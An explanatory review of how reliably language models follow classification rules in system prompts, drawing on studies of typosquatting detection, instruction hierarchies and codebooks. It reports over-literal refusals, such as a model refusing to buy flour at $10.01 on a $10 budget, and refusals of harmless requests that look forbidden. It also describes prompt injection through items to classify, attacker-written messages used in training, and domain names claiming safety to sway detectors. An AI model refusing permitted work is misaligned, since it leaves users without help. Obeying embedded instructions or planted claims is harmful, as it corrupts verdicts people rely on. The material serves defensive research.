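# How reliably language models follow classification rules written in a system prompt

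## What a prompted classifier is

A prompted classifier is a general language model that labels items using only written instructions, with no training on the task. A developer writes down the categories and the rules for telling them apart, then gives the model this text and the items to label, such as news reports, customer messages or web addresses. The model receives the items one at a time and answers each with the name of a category. Political scientists label reports of protests and political violence this way, and security researchers have tried the method on suspicious web domains. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, note that language models come close to paid crowd workers or beat them on many labelling tasks. This accuracy does not show which rule a model is applying when it labels an item correctly.

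### From predicting words to assigning labels

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the book's example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller probabilities to other words. More precisely, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while the German *Trägheit* takes three. To write a longer text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

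A prompt is the text that a model has to continue. A model that has only been trained to predict text often continues a prompt without following the instructions in it. An early GPT model, told to translate "The small dog" into French, produced "The small dog crossed the road." Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which is further training on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. Some of those instructions are labelling tasks. One is to give the sentiment of "The show was a big disappointment", and the response is "Negative". The model has therefore usually been trained on the general form of the task before anyone writes a classification prompt for it.

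The developer normally puts the rules in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and which the model has been trained to treat as standing instructions. The user message contains the item to classify. The model generates a reply, and an ordinary program reads that reply as a label.

*BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for text classification without training examples, uses a very simple version. Its prompt describes the model as a text classifier and requires exactly one letter as the answer. The prompt then gives the text, lists the candidate labels as options A, B, C and so on, and ends with the words "The correct option is letter". Each letter is a single token, so classification takes one next-token prediction, and the program only has to convert the letter back into a label.

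The options in that prompt are only label names, the words or codes that stand for the categories. Most working prompts also define each label, including what it covers, what it excludes and how to treat boundary cases, and often add thresholds or a list of checks. "Written rules" here means all of this. Some developers also include a few labelled examples, called demonstrations. A prompt with demonstrations is "few-shot" and one without is "zero-shot".

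The older way to build a classifier is to train it on labelled examples. Jurafsky and Martin give a small example with five film reviews, three negative and two positive. A simple algorithm, naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs under each label and uses the counts to estimate word probabilities. To score a new review for a label, it multiplies the probabilities of the review's words under that label by the label's share of the training reviews. For "predictable with no fun", the score is 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive, so the algorithm picks negative. Its rule for classifying reviews comes from the counts rather than from a written instruction that predictable films are bad, so five other reviews would have produced a different rule.

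Today's trained classifiers are usually neural networks, and they still depend on examples. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) contrasts instruction-tuned language models with the BERT family, a type of network that researchers commonly fine-tune for labelling. BERT models need large amounts of annotated data, whereas instruction-tuned models can classify with none. Prompting also doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and the instructions no longer have any effect once the conversation ends.

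A prompted classifier's written instructions look more like an even older kind of classifier, a program of handwritten rules. The open-source spam filter SpamAssassin has a rule for subject lines written entirely in capitals, and its code carries out that check on every email. A developer could put the same rule into a system prompt. The model would then condition on that text and might well respond as though it had checked the subject line, but nothing in next-token prediction forces the check to happen. Much of the difficulty with prompted classifiers arises because the model predicts a response to the rules instead of executing them as a program would.

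### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

The usual way to judge a classifier is to compare its answers with reference labels, which people normally assign. For example, in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) gave language models a web domain and a brand name and asked whether the domain belonged to the brand, yes or no. The domains came from 36 brands that phishing gangs often imitate. In the best run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could search the web and look up WHOIS records, which show who registered a domain. Its answers fall into four cells, which together are called a confusion matrix.

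| | Brand owns the domain | Brand does not own it |
|---|---|---|
| Model answered "yes" | 1,203 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) |
| Model answered "no" | 295 (false negatives) | 1,794 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, (1,203 + 1,794) / 3,293, or 91.0%. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, 1,203 / 1,204, or 99.9%. Recall is the share of the brand-owned domains that the model found, 1,203 / 1,498, or 80.3%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.89 here. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

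Accuracy alone can make a classifier look better than it is. A program that answered "no" to every question in this set would be right 54.5% of the time. The effect grows as the category of interest gets rarer. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but has a recall of zero. Newly registered domains are probably similarly lopsided, since most of them don't imitate anyone.

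The meaning of a false negative also depends on which answer counts as positive. Mashood and Nabeel count a genuine domain as a positive, so their 295 false negatives are genuine domains that the model classified as not genuine. In a security system, those domains would pass to the next stage as suspected fakes, so false negatives in the ownership test could become false positives in the fraud detector that follows it.

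With more than two labels, each label has its own precision and recall, which can be averaged in several ways. A macro-average treats every label equally, while pooling all the decisions first lets the common labels dominate. In the textbook's example of sorting email into urgent, normal and spam, macro-averaged precision is 0.60 and pooled precision is 0.73, because the classifier does well on spam and most of the mail is spam. Weighted F1, common in studies of text labelling, averages the F1 scores of the labels, weighting each by how often the label occurs, so frequent labels count for more here too.

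### A prompt for spotting look-alike domains

Typosquatting is registering web domains that resemble well-known ones, in the hope that people will mistype an address or miss the difference. The look-alike may misspell the name, make it plural or change the ending from .com to something else. In a related practice, combosquatting, the attacker keeps the name intact and adds a plausible word.

In March 2025 Welch published a system prompt for detecting such domains. It comes from a single-author paper that is mostly about fine-tuning, and Welch wrote it by trial and error with ChatGPT. The prompt carries little weight as evidence about language models in general, but it is a very useful example because it is short and contains nearly every kind of instruction that people put into classification prompts.

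Welch first gives the model the role of a cybersecurity analyst and tells it to compare domains by Levenshtein or Damerau-Levenshtein distance. Both are versions of edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. Levenshtein distance allows insertions, deletions and substitutions, and the Damerau version also counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as one change. Welch then lists seven patterns typical of typosquatting, followed by a set of checks on the structure of the domain name. Finally, Welch tells the model to answer True if the domain is a case of typosquatting and False if it is not, with no explanation.

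A program can easily read the one-word answer, but the answer contains no record of the distance, the patterns or the structural checks. A model that worked through the entire list would return the same word as a model that went by a general impression of the name.

The prompt is missing some important details if it is read as a procedure. It includes a distance calculation but doesn't specify how small a distance is suspicious. The right threshold is not obvious. Mashood and Nabeel mention google2.com, which Google owns and which is one insertion away from google.com. They also mention paypal-prepaid.com, a genuine domain that is eight insertions away from paypal.com. An attacker who added a different word of the same length would create a domain at the same distance. A limit of one edit would flag google2.com and let the attacker's domain through.

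An edit distance also needs two strings, and the user message supplies only one. Welch includes no list of genuine domains, so the model has to supply the other string from its training. How well this works depends on what the model has to recall. When Mashood and Nabeel asked four models, without any tools, which brand a domain was associated with, they answered correctly 62% to 89% of the time. This partly makes up for the missing list, since a model that can name the imitated brand can usually guess the brand's main address. But without tools, the same models recognised only 8% to 26% of brand-owned domains and answered "no" for nearly all the rest. WHOIS lookup reduced the share they missed from 74–92% to 20–33%. The models date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and newer ones may well recall more, but no model can recall a domain that a brand registered last week.

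The third hole is that the prompt has no rule for combining the checks. If a name is two edits from a famous one but matches none of the seven patterns and has nothing odd about its structure, the prompt does not determine whether the verdict is True or False, and two careful human analysts could reasonably disagree.

Human analysts would at least discuss the question and agree on a convention. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, point out that this happens all the time with codebooks, the written rules that researchers prepare for human annotators, and that the conventions are often never written down. Their example is a codebook for identifying statements in which politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement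 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Like those independent coders, a language model with a system prompt has only the written rules, and Welch's prompt is much less detailed than a social-science codebook.

### Correct verdicts and applied rules

Suppose the model receives paypa1.com, with the digit 1 in place of the final l in "paypal", and correctly answers True. It may have compared the domain with paypal.com and found a distance of one. But it could also have recognised the swap of 1 for l without any instruction, because security articles often describe that trick. It could have responded to the label, having learned what people generally mean by typosquatting, or it could lean towards True whenever a prompt talks about cybercrime. All four explanations lead to the same answer on this domain, so counting correct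 answers cannot distinguish between them.

Mishra and colleagues note that in text labelling generally, a correct prediction may reflect the supplied definition, the model's prior associations with the label name, or patterns in the demonstrations. In a normal test, all three lead to the same answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found a similar problem in the rules that models gave for solving abstract grid puzzles. When the puzzles were in text form, about 30% of the rules that counted as correct were not the rule the puzzle was meant to illustrate. For one group of puzzles the share was 71%. The models had to discover these rules, and a written rule should be easier to pick up, so these figures don't estimate how often this happens in prompted classifiers. They do show that correct answers reached on an unintended basis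 are common enough to be worth testing for.

Rule adherence is the degree to which a model's verdicts depend on the written rules, as distinct from how often those verdicts are correct. For an item *x*, let *y* be the reference label, *r*(*x*) the verdict that the written rules imply, and *m*(*x*) the model's verdict. Accuracy is the share of items where *m*(*x*) = *y*. If the rules are good and the test items ordinary, *r*(*x*) and *y* are the same for almost every item, and a model that ignores the rules can match both. To find out whether the rules affect the verdicts, a tester has to change the rules to some other *r*′ and see whether *m* changes too, or choose items where the rules imply a different verdict from the one the model would probably give without them.

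A model can also apply a rule faithfully and get the answer wrong, as it would if it labeled google2.com True under a strict one-edit rule. Tai and Li therefore don't treat every disagreement with a reference label as the model's mistake. They go back to the documents and check the written rule. If it clearly supports the reference label, the model erred. If it clearly supports the model's answer, the reference label is suspect. If the wording is incomplete or contradictory, the codebook is defective, and sometimes the only way to settle a case is to add a criterion that the original concept didn't contain.

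The difference matters to a developer when the rules change. Suppose a company decides that its detector should allow any domain with a hyphen after the brand name, because its marketing department keeps registering them. Adding a sentence to the prompt should be enough if the detector's earlier verdicts came from the written rules. But if they came from the model's general idea of a suspicious domain, the new sentence may change very little, and the developer could not have predicted this from the detector's high accuracy before the change.

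Welch's prompt leaves *r*(*x*) undefined for many domains because it gives no threshold, list or way to combine the checks. With a rule such as "answer True if the name is within two edits of any domain on this list", a few lines of code could work out the implied verdict for every item and compare it with the model's. Welch's prompt allows that comparison only for blatant cases, where the rules and the model's habits are most likely to agree anyway.

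## How a system prompt acts on a model

Welch's detector gives the model a system prompt and a domain name. A rule in the system prompt can affect the verdict only by changing what the model predicts after processing both.

### One sequence of tokens

Before the model runs, a program joins the messages using a chat template, a fixed pattern that developers publish with the model. The template usually places special tokens around the system prompt and the user message to mark where each starts and stops, then adds a marker that opens the model's reply. For paypa1.com, the model receives one sequence, with Welch's instructions near the front and the domain near the end. Only the markers and the order of the text separate the developer's rules from the item.

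Templates vary. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that the published template for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, puts the system text at the start of the conversation with no tokens to identify it. Some templates also add material. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, studied three model families whose templates all put descriptions of any available tools in the same turn as the developer's instructions.

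The model then generates its answer one token at a time. If *s* is the system prompt, *x* the item and *a*₁, *a*₂, … the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

*P*(*a*₁ | *s*, *x*) × *P*(*a*₂ | *s*, *x*, *a*₁) × *P*(*a*₃ | *s*, *x*, *a*₁, *a*₂) × …

The system prompt appears in every factor, so it conditions every token of a long answer. A one-word answer has essentially one factor, and the verdict depends on whether True or False has the higher probability given *s* and *x*. Adding a sentence to the prompt may shift those two probabilities, but the formula does not guarantee that the shift will match the sentence's meaning.

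Mu and colleagues tried making the shift larger. In a technique with the confusing name of classifier-free guidance, a program runs the model with and without the system prompt and scores each possible next token as

log *P*(without) + γ × [log *P*(with) − log *P*(without)].

Setting γ to 1 gives the model's ordinary behaviour, and a higher value exaggerates the difference the system prompt makes. With the best settings for each test, this raised the pass rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, from 61.9% to 78.8% on one test of following a system prompt. So in many of the failures, the prompt probably pushed the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough.

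### Precedence comes from training

Developers expect the system prompt to take precedence when a later message contradicts it. Mu and colleagues stress that nothing in a language model enforces this the way an operating system blocks a program that lacks permission, although people often compare the two. The precedence comes from training, so it can fail by accident or under attack.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a precise version of the behaviour that OpenAI trains for. They rank instructions by source: the model provider's system message first, then the application developer's message, the user's message and finally the output of tools. (The first two both count as system prompts in the sense used here.) Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of source *i*. Going down the ranking,

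*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if some response can satisfy it together with every instruction above it, and ignore it otherwise. This rule defines what training should reward. No program computes which responses satisfy the instructions while the model is running.

Each training task in IH-Challenge has a high-ranking instruction, such as a demand for valid JSON, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks the response. A second language model writes a message meant to cause a violation, tries it on the model being trained, and revises it based on the result. Reinforcement learning then makes responses that pass the check more likely. In one family of tasks, which is close to classification, the model must find the last city named in a message,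 choosing from a short list, and output it in a fixed form. Another family contains harmless requests that look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. Without such tasks, a model could score well by refusing whenever it saw the word "password". After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average across 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

Supervised training can teach the same habit from written examples. Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 system prompts from real chat assistants and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about five user messages that agreed with each prompt and five that conflicted with it. They trained a model to imitate GPT-4o's replies to these messages. In a second stage, the model learned to prefer those replies to ones from Mistral 7B, a weaker model that ignored system prompts more often. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025)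 describes a similar mixture for reinforcement learning, in which Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompt. In all three cases the model learns from other people's prompts, so the habit may not carry over to a new developer's prompt.

### How often the system prompt wins

Mu and colleagues tested this on 14 realistic system prompts kept out of training. They wrote 239 user messages that either agreed or clearly conflicted with the prompts, without special attack techniques. One prompt restricted an assistant to sales emails, and the user asked for an email to Tim Cook about cancelling an Apple TV subscription. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the email, while GPT-4o declined. In another 504 cases, the researchers filled the conversation with demonstrations of an unrelated task to distract the model. GPT-4o graded the replies, and its grades matched the researchers'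 on 94% of the 134 they checked by hand. Guo and colleagues later ran both sets of cases on GPT-5-Mini.

| Model | Handwritten cases passed | Distractor cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| The same, after both stages of Mu and colleagues' training | 66.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 82% | 88% |
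| The same, after IH-Challenge training | 89% | 95% |

Model size explains little of this. An 8-billion-parameter model with the right training data did better than GPT-4o on both sets. Models have improved since early 2025, but even the best one in the table failed about one in nine handwritten cases, and a developer can't tell in advance which cases a model will fail.

Laddha and colleagues tested how an instruction's position affects whether a model follows it over a conflicting one. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios with instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different naming styles for the same field. After reviewing the scenarios, they moved the instructions around without changing their wording and collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. The results varied widely by model family. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models followed a line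 at the start of the system prompt over a later, conflicting line in only 6% to 17% of decided cases, and the newer Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did so in 63% and 76%. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the ranking described above, though the families differ in other ways too.

These percentages leave out replies that followed neither line, and the larger gpt-oss model drops from 76% to 51% when those replies are included. The scenarios also mostly imitate software agents rather than classifiers. The results for contradictions within a single message may be more useful for prompted classifiers. When two conflicting lines were both in the system prompt, each model tested followed the second only 11% to 36% of the time. So if a codebook contains two rules that imply different labels for an item, their order could determine the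 label. The developer probably wouldn't be alerted, since at most 2.9% of decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged.

### More instructions, fewer of them kept

Models struggle to follow a long list of rules, even without any conflict. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring particular text under a particular condition, and then sent messages that triggered them. All five models tested, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, could handle a few rules, but their pass rates fell towards zero as more were added. The real prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained 5.1 checkable rules on average, while Welch's has at least ten instructions if each pattern and check is counted separately.

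In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) ran a larger test on newer models. Each model had to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, all of which a program could check. Five rules were always included and set things like the word count and the closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that satisfied every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
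|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some decline is inevitable, because an essay that follows 79 of 80 rules still counts as a failure. But the decline is steeper than this scoring explains. Sonnet 5 satisfied all of the first ten rules 93.8% of the time. If each rule failed independently and the added rules were as hard as the first ten, it would satisfy 40 rules about 0.938⁴, or 77%, of the time. It managed 23.8%. The added rules were easier on average, so the model must have followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew.

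Whether the rules worked better in the system prompt or the user message depended on the model. At 160 rules, moving the same rules from the system prompt to the user message raised the share of individual rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, but lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B. Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

These figures do not measure error rates for classifiers, because Eliav's rules all constrain the same output at once, whereas a classifier outputs one word and most of its rules describe the input. If a domain matches one of Welch's seven patterns, the model may need only that pattern to classify it correctly. The adventure game is a better analogy, since its rules apply only when the input meets a condition. Eliav's models are also not their makers' largest, and the two Qwen models ran without written-out reasoning. Still,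 a developer who keeps adding exceptions to a prompt should expect the model to follow some of the older rules less reliably, and a one-word answer will not show which ones.

### Keeping to the answer format

Models may follow instructions about the form of the answer most reliably. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) needed answers that a program could score, so in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* they checked how much a system prompt helped. They used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, and Phi-3.5-mini, a model with under four billion parameters. The system prompt told the model to respond only with True or False. They ran the task with zero, two and four labelled examples, with and without that prompt.

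Without the system prompt or any examples, almost none of the answers were usable. Examples alone helped a lot, but some answers were still unusable. With the system prompt, almost every answer had the right form even without examples, and adding examples hardly changed accuracy.

When there was no system prompt, the examples also skewed the model's answers. Half of the examples were toxic, and the answers drifted towards an even split, although only 10.8% of the comments in the collection are toxic. The model had apparently picked up the proportions of the examples along with their format. A one-sentence instruction fixed the format without skewing the answers.

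This result comes from one small model on one task, and it doesn't show whether the model applied a definition of toxicity. In the wider study, Desai and colleagues dropped 4 of their 56 benchmarks because some models didn't keep to the format. On one of the four, Llama 2 70B gave no scorable answer to any question, despite a system prompt telling it to respond only with the answer. This was partly because of a 25-token cap, which left little room for a model that began with an explanation.

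### The item is also text

A chat assistant is usually meant to do what a message asks, whereas a classifier has to judge the message, which arrives through the same channel and may contain instructions. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) includes a simple case in which the system prompt asks for the language of the user's message, and the message is an English request to summarise a text. The right answer is "English", and a model that starts summarising has mistaken the message it should classify for an instruction. In one version, the system prompt also tells the model not to be affected by instructions in the input.

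The ranking of instructions described earlier only partly solves this, because a model that follows it still obeys lower-ranking instructions that are compatible with higher-ranking ones. If the item contains an instruction to reply in capitals and the system prompt doesn't specify capitalisation, "ENGLISH" satisfies both. A model that follows the ranking perfectly could output it, and a program that expects "English" might reject the answer. A classifier should not follow any instruction in the item, even a harmless one.

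Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, built training data that comes closer to this. In one example, the system prompt says to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message says to swap the capital and small letters in the system prompt. The correct response wraps the user's message in tags without carrying it out. Chen and colleagues say this teaches the model to treat the system instruction as a function and the user's message as its data.

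They generated 9,544 such pairs, used Python to compute the right and wrong responses, and trained two models to prefer the right ones. They then divided each model's performance with a conflicting instruction by its performance without one. On four benchmarks of other tasks, this ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. They did not test the models against attackers who adapt to the new training.

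Text can also influence a verdict without giving any instruction. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) studied domain names that contain a claim about themselves, such as that they are safe or approved by a brand. Anyone who registers a domain can put such a claim in it, so the claim proves nothing. Chiba and colleagues constructed look-alike names for 64 brands and compared each claim with an unrelated word of the same length. Five models made a total of 622,080 judgments of the names under 18 versions of the prompt.

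Depending on the model and the prompt, the claims could cut or raise the share of names that triggered an alert by tens of percentage points, even though every prompt told the model not to assume facts about ownership or reputation that the input did not supply. In one setup, a model flagged every look-alike that had no added word and none of the official domains, which would be a perfect score on an ordinary test. The claims still halved its alerts compared with the control words.

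Including the brand's official domain in the prompt, which Welch does not do, almost eliminated the effect of safety claims on one model but left a large effect on others. The models Chiba and colleagues tested are fairly small or more than a year old. Stronger models may be less affected, but the study gives no evidence of this. Training a model to rank instructions doesn't obviously help, because a claim of safety is not an instruction that another could overrule. Chiba and colleagues recommend checking independent evidence before trusting a name.

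The choice of control can change the result of such a test. In the study, one claim of safety seemed to reduce alerts by 73 points compared with a neutral word, but had almost no effect compared with a control that shared its grammatical form. Most of the apparent effect therefore had nothing to do with the claim of safety. The models also gave different verdicts on identical inputs in 0.4% to 6.1% of repeated pairs, even with random sampling turned off. Anyone testing a change to a rule therefore needs to know how many verdicts would flip without it.

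### Rules applied too literally

A rule can also have too much effect, when a model applies it where the rule's author would have made an exception. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, describes an experiment by DiSorbo, Ju and Aral in which a model with a $10 budget for flour almost always refused to buy it at $10.01, though most people would pay the extra cent.

Khan tried to correct this with a system prompt that instructs the model to identify the purpose behind a rule, decide whether the rule is a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and weigh the results of keeping and breaking it. On 20 invented scenarios, GPT-4o made the decision Khan considered sensible in 16 cases without the prompt and in 19 with it. When asked to think step by step instead, it did so in 15, and in some cases the model used the extra steps to justify the literal reading. A gain of three scenarios, judged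 against Khan's own answers, is weak evidence that the prompt works. The individual replies are more informative. Without the prompt, GPT-4o refused to buy a $1,501.50 laptop on a $1,500 budget and described the limit as strict.

An instruction about format can have the same effect. In one of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues dropped, the system prompt required a single-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions called for a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that obeyed the instruction could not answer them correctly. Of the 53 models in the study, 47 got all 52 questions wrong, though some may have failed for other reasons. The same problem can easily arise when a classifier allows only True or False but the domain name alone isn't enough to decide.

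Applying rules literally isn't always clearly a fault in a classifier. If a strict one-edit rule catches google2.com, the developer can add an exception for domains that Google owns. A prompt like Khan's would let the model make that exception itself. The model might then classify more domains correctly, but the written rules would no longer determine the verdict.

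## Role, wording and layout compared with the content of the rules

Welch's prompt first gives the model the role of cybersecurity analyst, then gives the rules. Many developers start this way. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often recommends giving the model a role such as "tax expert". Other common advice is about layout, such as using headings and bullet points. A role or a layout gives the model little information about which domains count as typosquatting, so if they change many of the classifier's verdicts, the written rules affect those verdicts less than they seem to.

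The most thorough comparison comes from experimental economics. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) turned three codebooks for human annotators into prompts, varied the parts of each prompt independently, and sent about 703,000 requests to four models.

### Three codebooks, taken apart

One codebook covers messages from a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. The annotator decides whether a message is a promise or empty talk. The other two codebooks cover strategic thinking, one in a voting game and one in a set of coordination games. For these, the annotator assigns a level. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the other players, a level-1 player responds to what level-0 players would do, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. Promises are common in ordinary text, so a model probably has a good idea of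 what one is before it sees the codebook. It has probably seen far less about levels of strategic thinking, a technical scheme from game theory.

Two people had labelled each message independently. Çelebi and Penczynski kept only the messages on which the two agreed, which left 1,494 for promises, 493 for the voting game and 851 for the coordination games.

Çelebi and Penczynski split each codebook into classification instructions, a description of the experiment, the underlying theory (for the strategic tasks only) and worked examples. The full classification instructions typically had 6 to 15 bullet points per category, covering inclusions, edge cases and boundary rules. The short version was a single sentence. For the voting game, it was an instruction to give a level from 0 to 3, with no explanation of the levels. The description and the theory each came in four lengths, from the complete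 text down to nothing. Combining these versions gave 32 prompts for each strategic task and 8 for promises. In further experiments, they varied the layout and added or removed the examples, a role, a sentence naming the game and written-out reasoning. They tested GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters.

A small gap between two prompts may be run-to-run noise, so the study uses McNemar's test, which considers only the items that exactly one of the two prompts got right. Let *b* be the number that only the first prompt got right and *c* the number that only the second did. If the prompts are equally good, *b* and *c* should be similar. A common form of the test computes

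(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Çelebi and Penczynski count a difference as significant if the value is above 10.8, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. For 40 items, a 20 to 20 split gives a value of 0, and a 32 to 8 split gives 14.4, which is significant.

This method compares accuracy well, but it can miss changes that matter to a developer. A new layout that corrected 20 labels and made 20 correct ones wrong would count as having no effect. The threshold for significance is also strict. If 40 of the 493 voting messages changed between right and wrong, the net change would have to reach 22 messages, or 4.5 percentage points. A null result in this study therefore rules out a large shift in accuracy, but individual verdicts may still have changed.

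### Rules help most when the label is unfamiliar

The table shows GPT 5.4's accuracy in percent. "Full text" means everything in the codebook except the examples. Some entries are the sum of a reported score and a reported gain, so they may be off by 0.1.

| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| One line and reasoning | 82.7 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
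| One line and examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full text | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full text and reasoning | 73.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Full text and examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

On both strategic tasks, the full text raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Some gain was almost inevitable because the one-line prompt doesn't explain the levels, but the increase still shows that the model's classifications on these tasks depended heavily on the written text. On promises, the full text raised accuracy by one point, which was not significant.

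The definition of a promise also seems to have left out something about how the annotators used the label. Adding the codebook's 21 examples to the one-line prompt raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and with the examples included, the full text made no significant difference. Such an omission would fit Tai and Li's point that annotators' conventions often go unwritten. The two annotators on this task reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48 before resolving their disagreements, so the definition left people uncertain too.

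For the coordination games, the examples were a poorer substitute for the text, reaching 70.0% against 81.0%. But that codebook has only five examples, so the gap may be due more to their number than to the task.

The table gives GPT 5.4's scores at a high reasoning setting. On the voting game, reasoning with the one-line prompt lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, possibly because the model had to reason about levels that the prompt didn't define. With the full text, reasoning made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that reasoning cannot replace missing content.

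That conclusion holds for the strategic tasks but not for promises. With reasoning on, GPT 5.4 was 9.7 points less accurate at classifying promises when given the full text than when given one line. It may have applied the written definition more strictly than the annotators did, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

The prompt affected the other models somewhat differently. With the full text, reasoning raised their accuracy on promises by 6.5 to 9.4 points. The two smaller models classified the voting messages best when they had the full classification instructions but little or no background about the game and the theory. Çelebi and Penczynski summarise the results with the full text and examples as 82–88% agreement with the human labels, but this is GPT 5.4's range. The other three models scored 68–87%.

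Çelebi and Penczynski lengthened GPT 5.4's codebooks by 50% to 275%, either with relevant explanation or with the same amount of irrelevant text, and neither addition significantly changed its performance. The original codebooks, which included instructions about payment and software, worked about as well as the cleaned versions. This is compatible with Eliav's finding that models follow each rule less reliably as a list grows, because Eliav added new rules, whereas the text added here explained existing rules or was irrelevant.

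These are favourable conditions for a written codebook. The economists defined their categories with formal models, and the players wrote about a narrow subject under known rules. Dropping every message the annotators disagreed on probably helped too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated the labelling in 14 political science papers with 13 models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers. The models disagreed with one another much more on texts the human coders also disagreed on. Çelebi and Penczynski's test sets exclude most such texts, so a classifier that has to label everything would probably be less accurate, and perhaps less stable.

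### What an expert role changes

Adding only a role, such as a behavioural economist with expertise in level-k reasoning, never had a significant effect on any of the four models when the prompt contained the full text. Naming the game helped GPT 5.4 by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 points on the coordination games, even though the rest of the prompt described the game at length.

Adding a role, the name of the game or both to one-line prompts had more significant effects, but their direction varied. In nine comparisons for each model, the small Qwen model improved in four and the large one got worse in four. The small model's gains came from the sentence naming the game. A role can supply a similar cue if nothing else in the prompt identifies the subject. Welch's prompt already asks about typosquatting and lists its typical patterns, so "cybersecurity analyst" adds very little information.

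Earlier research on factual questions had cast doubt on expert roles. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions with nine open models. No role significantly improved accuracy over using no role, and some reduced it. Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy considerably, but methods for choosing it in advance often did no better than picking at random. This is roughly the expected result if roles change answers unpredictably, since at least one of 162 attempts at a question is likely to be right.

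However, roles have some effect beyond that of simply rewording the prompt. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 roles with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". On all seven models and five datasets, answers varied more across the roles than across the paraphrases.

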